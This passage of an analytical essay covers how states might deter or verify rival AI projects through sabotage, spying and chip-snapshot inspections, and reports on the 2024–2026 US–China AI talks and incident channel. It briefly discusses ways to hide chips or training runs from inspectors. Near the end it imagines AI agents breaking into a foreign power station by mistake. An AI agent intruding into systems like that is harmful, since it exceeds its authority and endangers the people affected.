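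The proposal works like Debs and Monteiro's case of perfect observation, in which the threat is so credible that nobody has to carry it out. Critics object that states may not be able to observe enough. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until missiles are on their way, but a state that wants to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, when there may be little to see. The potential gain from a bid for dominance is also enormous, so in the example a rival would have to detect nearly every attempt for deterrence to work.

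Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's answer relies partly on spying. AI companies are large organisations that foreign governments can infiltrate or hack, and better intelligence would make a state less likely to sabotage a harmless project by mistake. This is plausible for today's companies but less convincing for a secret government project, which would probably be much better guarded. Their strategy also calls for tighter security around AI models to keep terrorists from stealing them, which would make spying harder. Spying deters B only if B believes it works, but A may be unwilling to reveal what its spies have found.

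They also describe a warning sign that may be easier to recognise than a general level of ability: a project that hands AI research over to AI systems so that each generation rapidly builds the next. Doing this on a large scale would probably take a great many chips, but a data centre whose AI systems do research looks the same from above as one whose systems do customer service.

Finally, they suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's project and report only whether it broke the rules. These inspections would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the sealed inspections described earlier.

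Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. If the developer keeps copies of its model in several places, destroying one data centre may only delay the project. Suppose an attack in the secret build-up example works half the time. If A can't observe B, B builds two thirds of the time and A attacks 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as it would if attacks always worked. If attacks worked less than a third of the time, A would never attack and B would always build.

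### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement to limit AI projects would be safer if each side could check the other without spying. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might verify limits on training large models. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its current model weights. Inspectors choose some chips, and the owner has to show that the snapshots from those chips came from a declared training run. The inspectors can repeat small parts of that run to check the owner's records. They also track chip sales so that the owner can't keep a hidden stock.

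Inspectors would need few samples. Suppose 5 per cent of the snapshots come from a secret training run. If inspectors check 60 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking five gives a 23 per cent chance, which is enough to deter B in the original example. If the project is worth ten times its cost, deterring B takes a 90 per cent chance, which requires 45 samples.

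These figures assume that the inspectors find the secret run in time and can tell it apart from a declared one. Random checks also can't cover chips the inspectors don't know about. A country that makes its own chips could hide some before anyone counted them, so verification gets harder the longer the two sides wait. Verifying a limit on training also wouldn't reveal what the owner does with a model afterwards, such as running thousands of copies to do research.

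One side may reject even a technically sound monitoring scheme, because monitoring can expose a state to attack. Coe and Vaynman found this with weapons inspections, and a list of every large group of chips would also identify targets for sabotage.

### The channel between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers are still far from such an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials came to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese side treated this as an academic concern and raised American export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, who was then US national security advisor, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Later in 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

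Interest revived in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the US and Chinese governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed at a Washington summit later that month to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue.

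The US and China left most of the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary published after the summit, lists similar tasks for the next round, including agreeing on a definition of major risks and setting rules on what each side must report and how soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

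Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

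UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next round of the US-China AI dialogue to 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as upcoming. As of late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had therefore agreed to create a channel but had announced no rules for using it. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

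These agreements don't let either country check what the other is building. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which could help them interpret each other's published results in the same way but wouldn't reveal undisclosed models.

The channel could be more useful after an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station by mistake, both governments would want to avoid a war, so both would have an interest in sharing the truth. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. China would have more reason to believe the explanation if it came with the agents' logs and instructions and Chinese engineers could check them. Those records might also reveal how the agents got in, so the United States could be reluctant to share them. According to VOA, Triolo expects how long the channel lasts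 to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.
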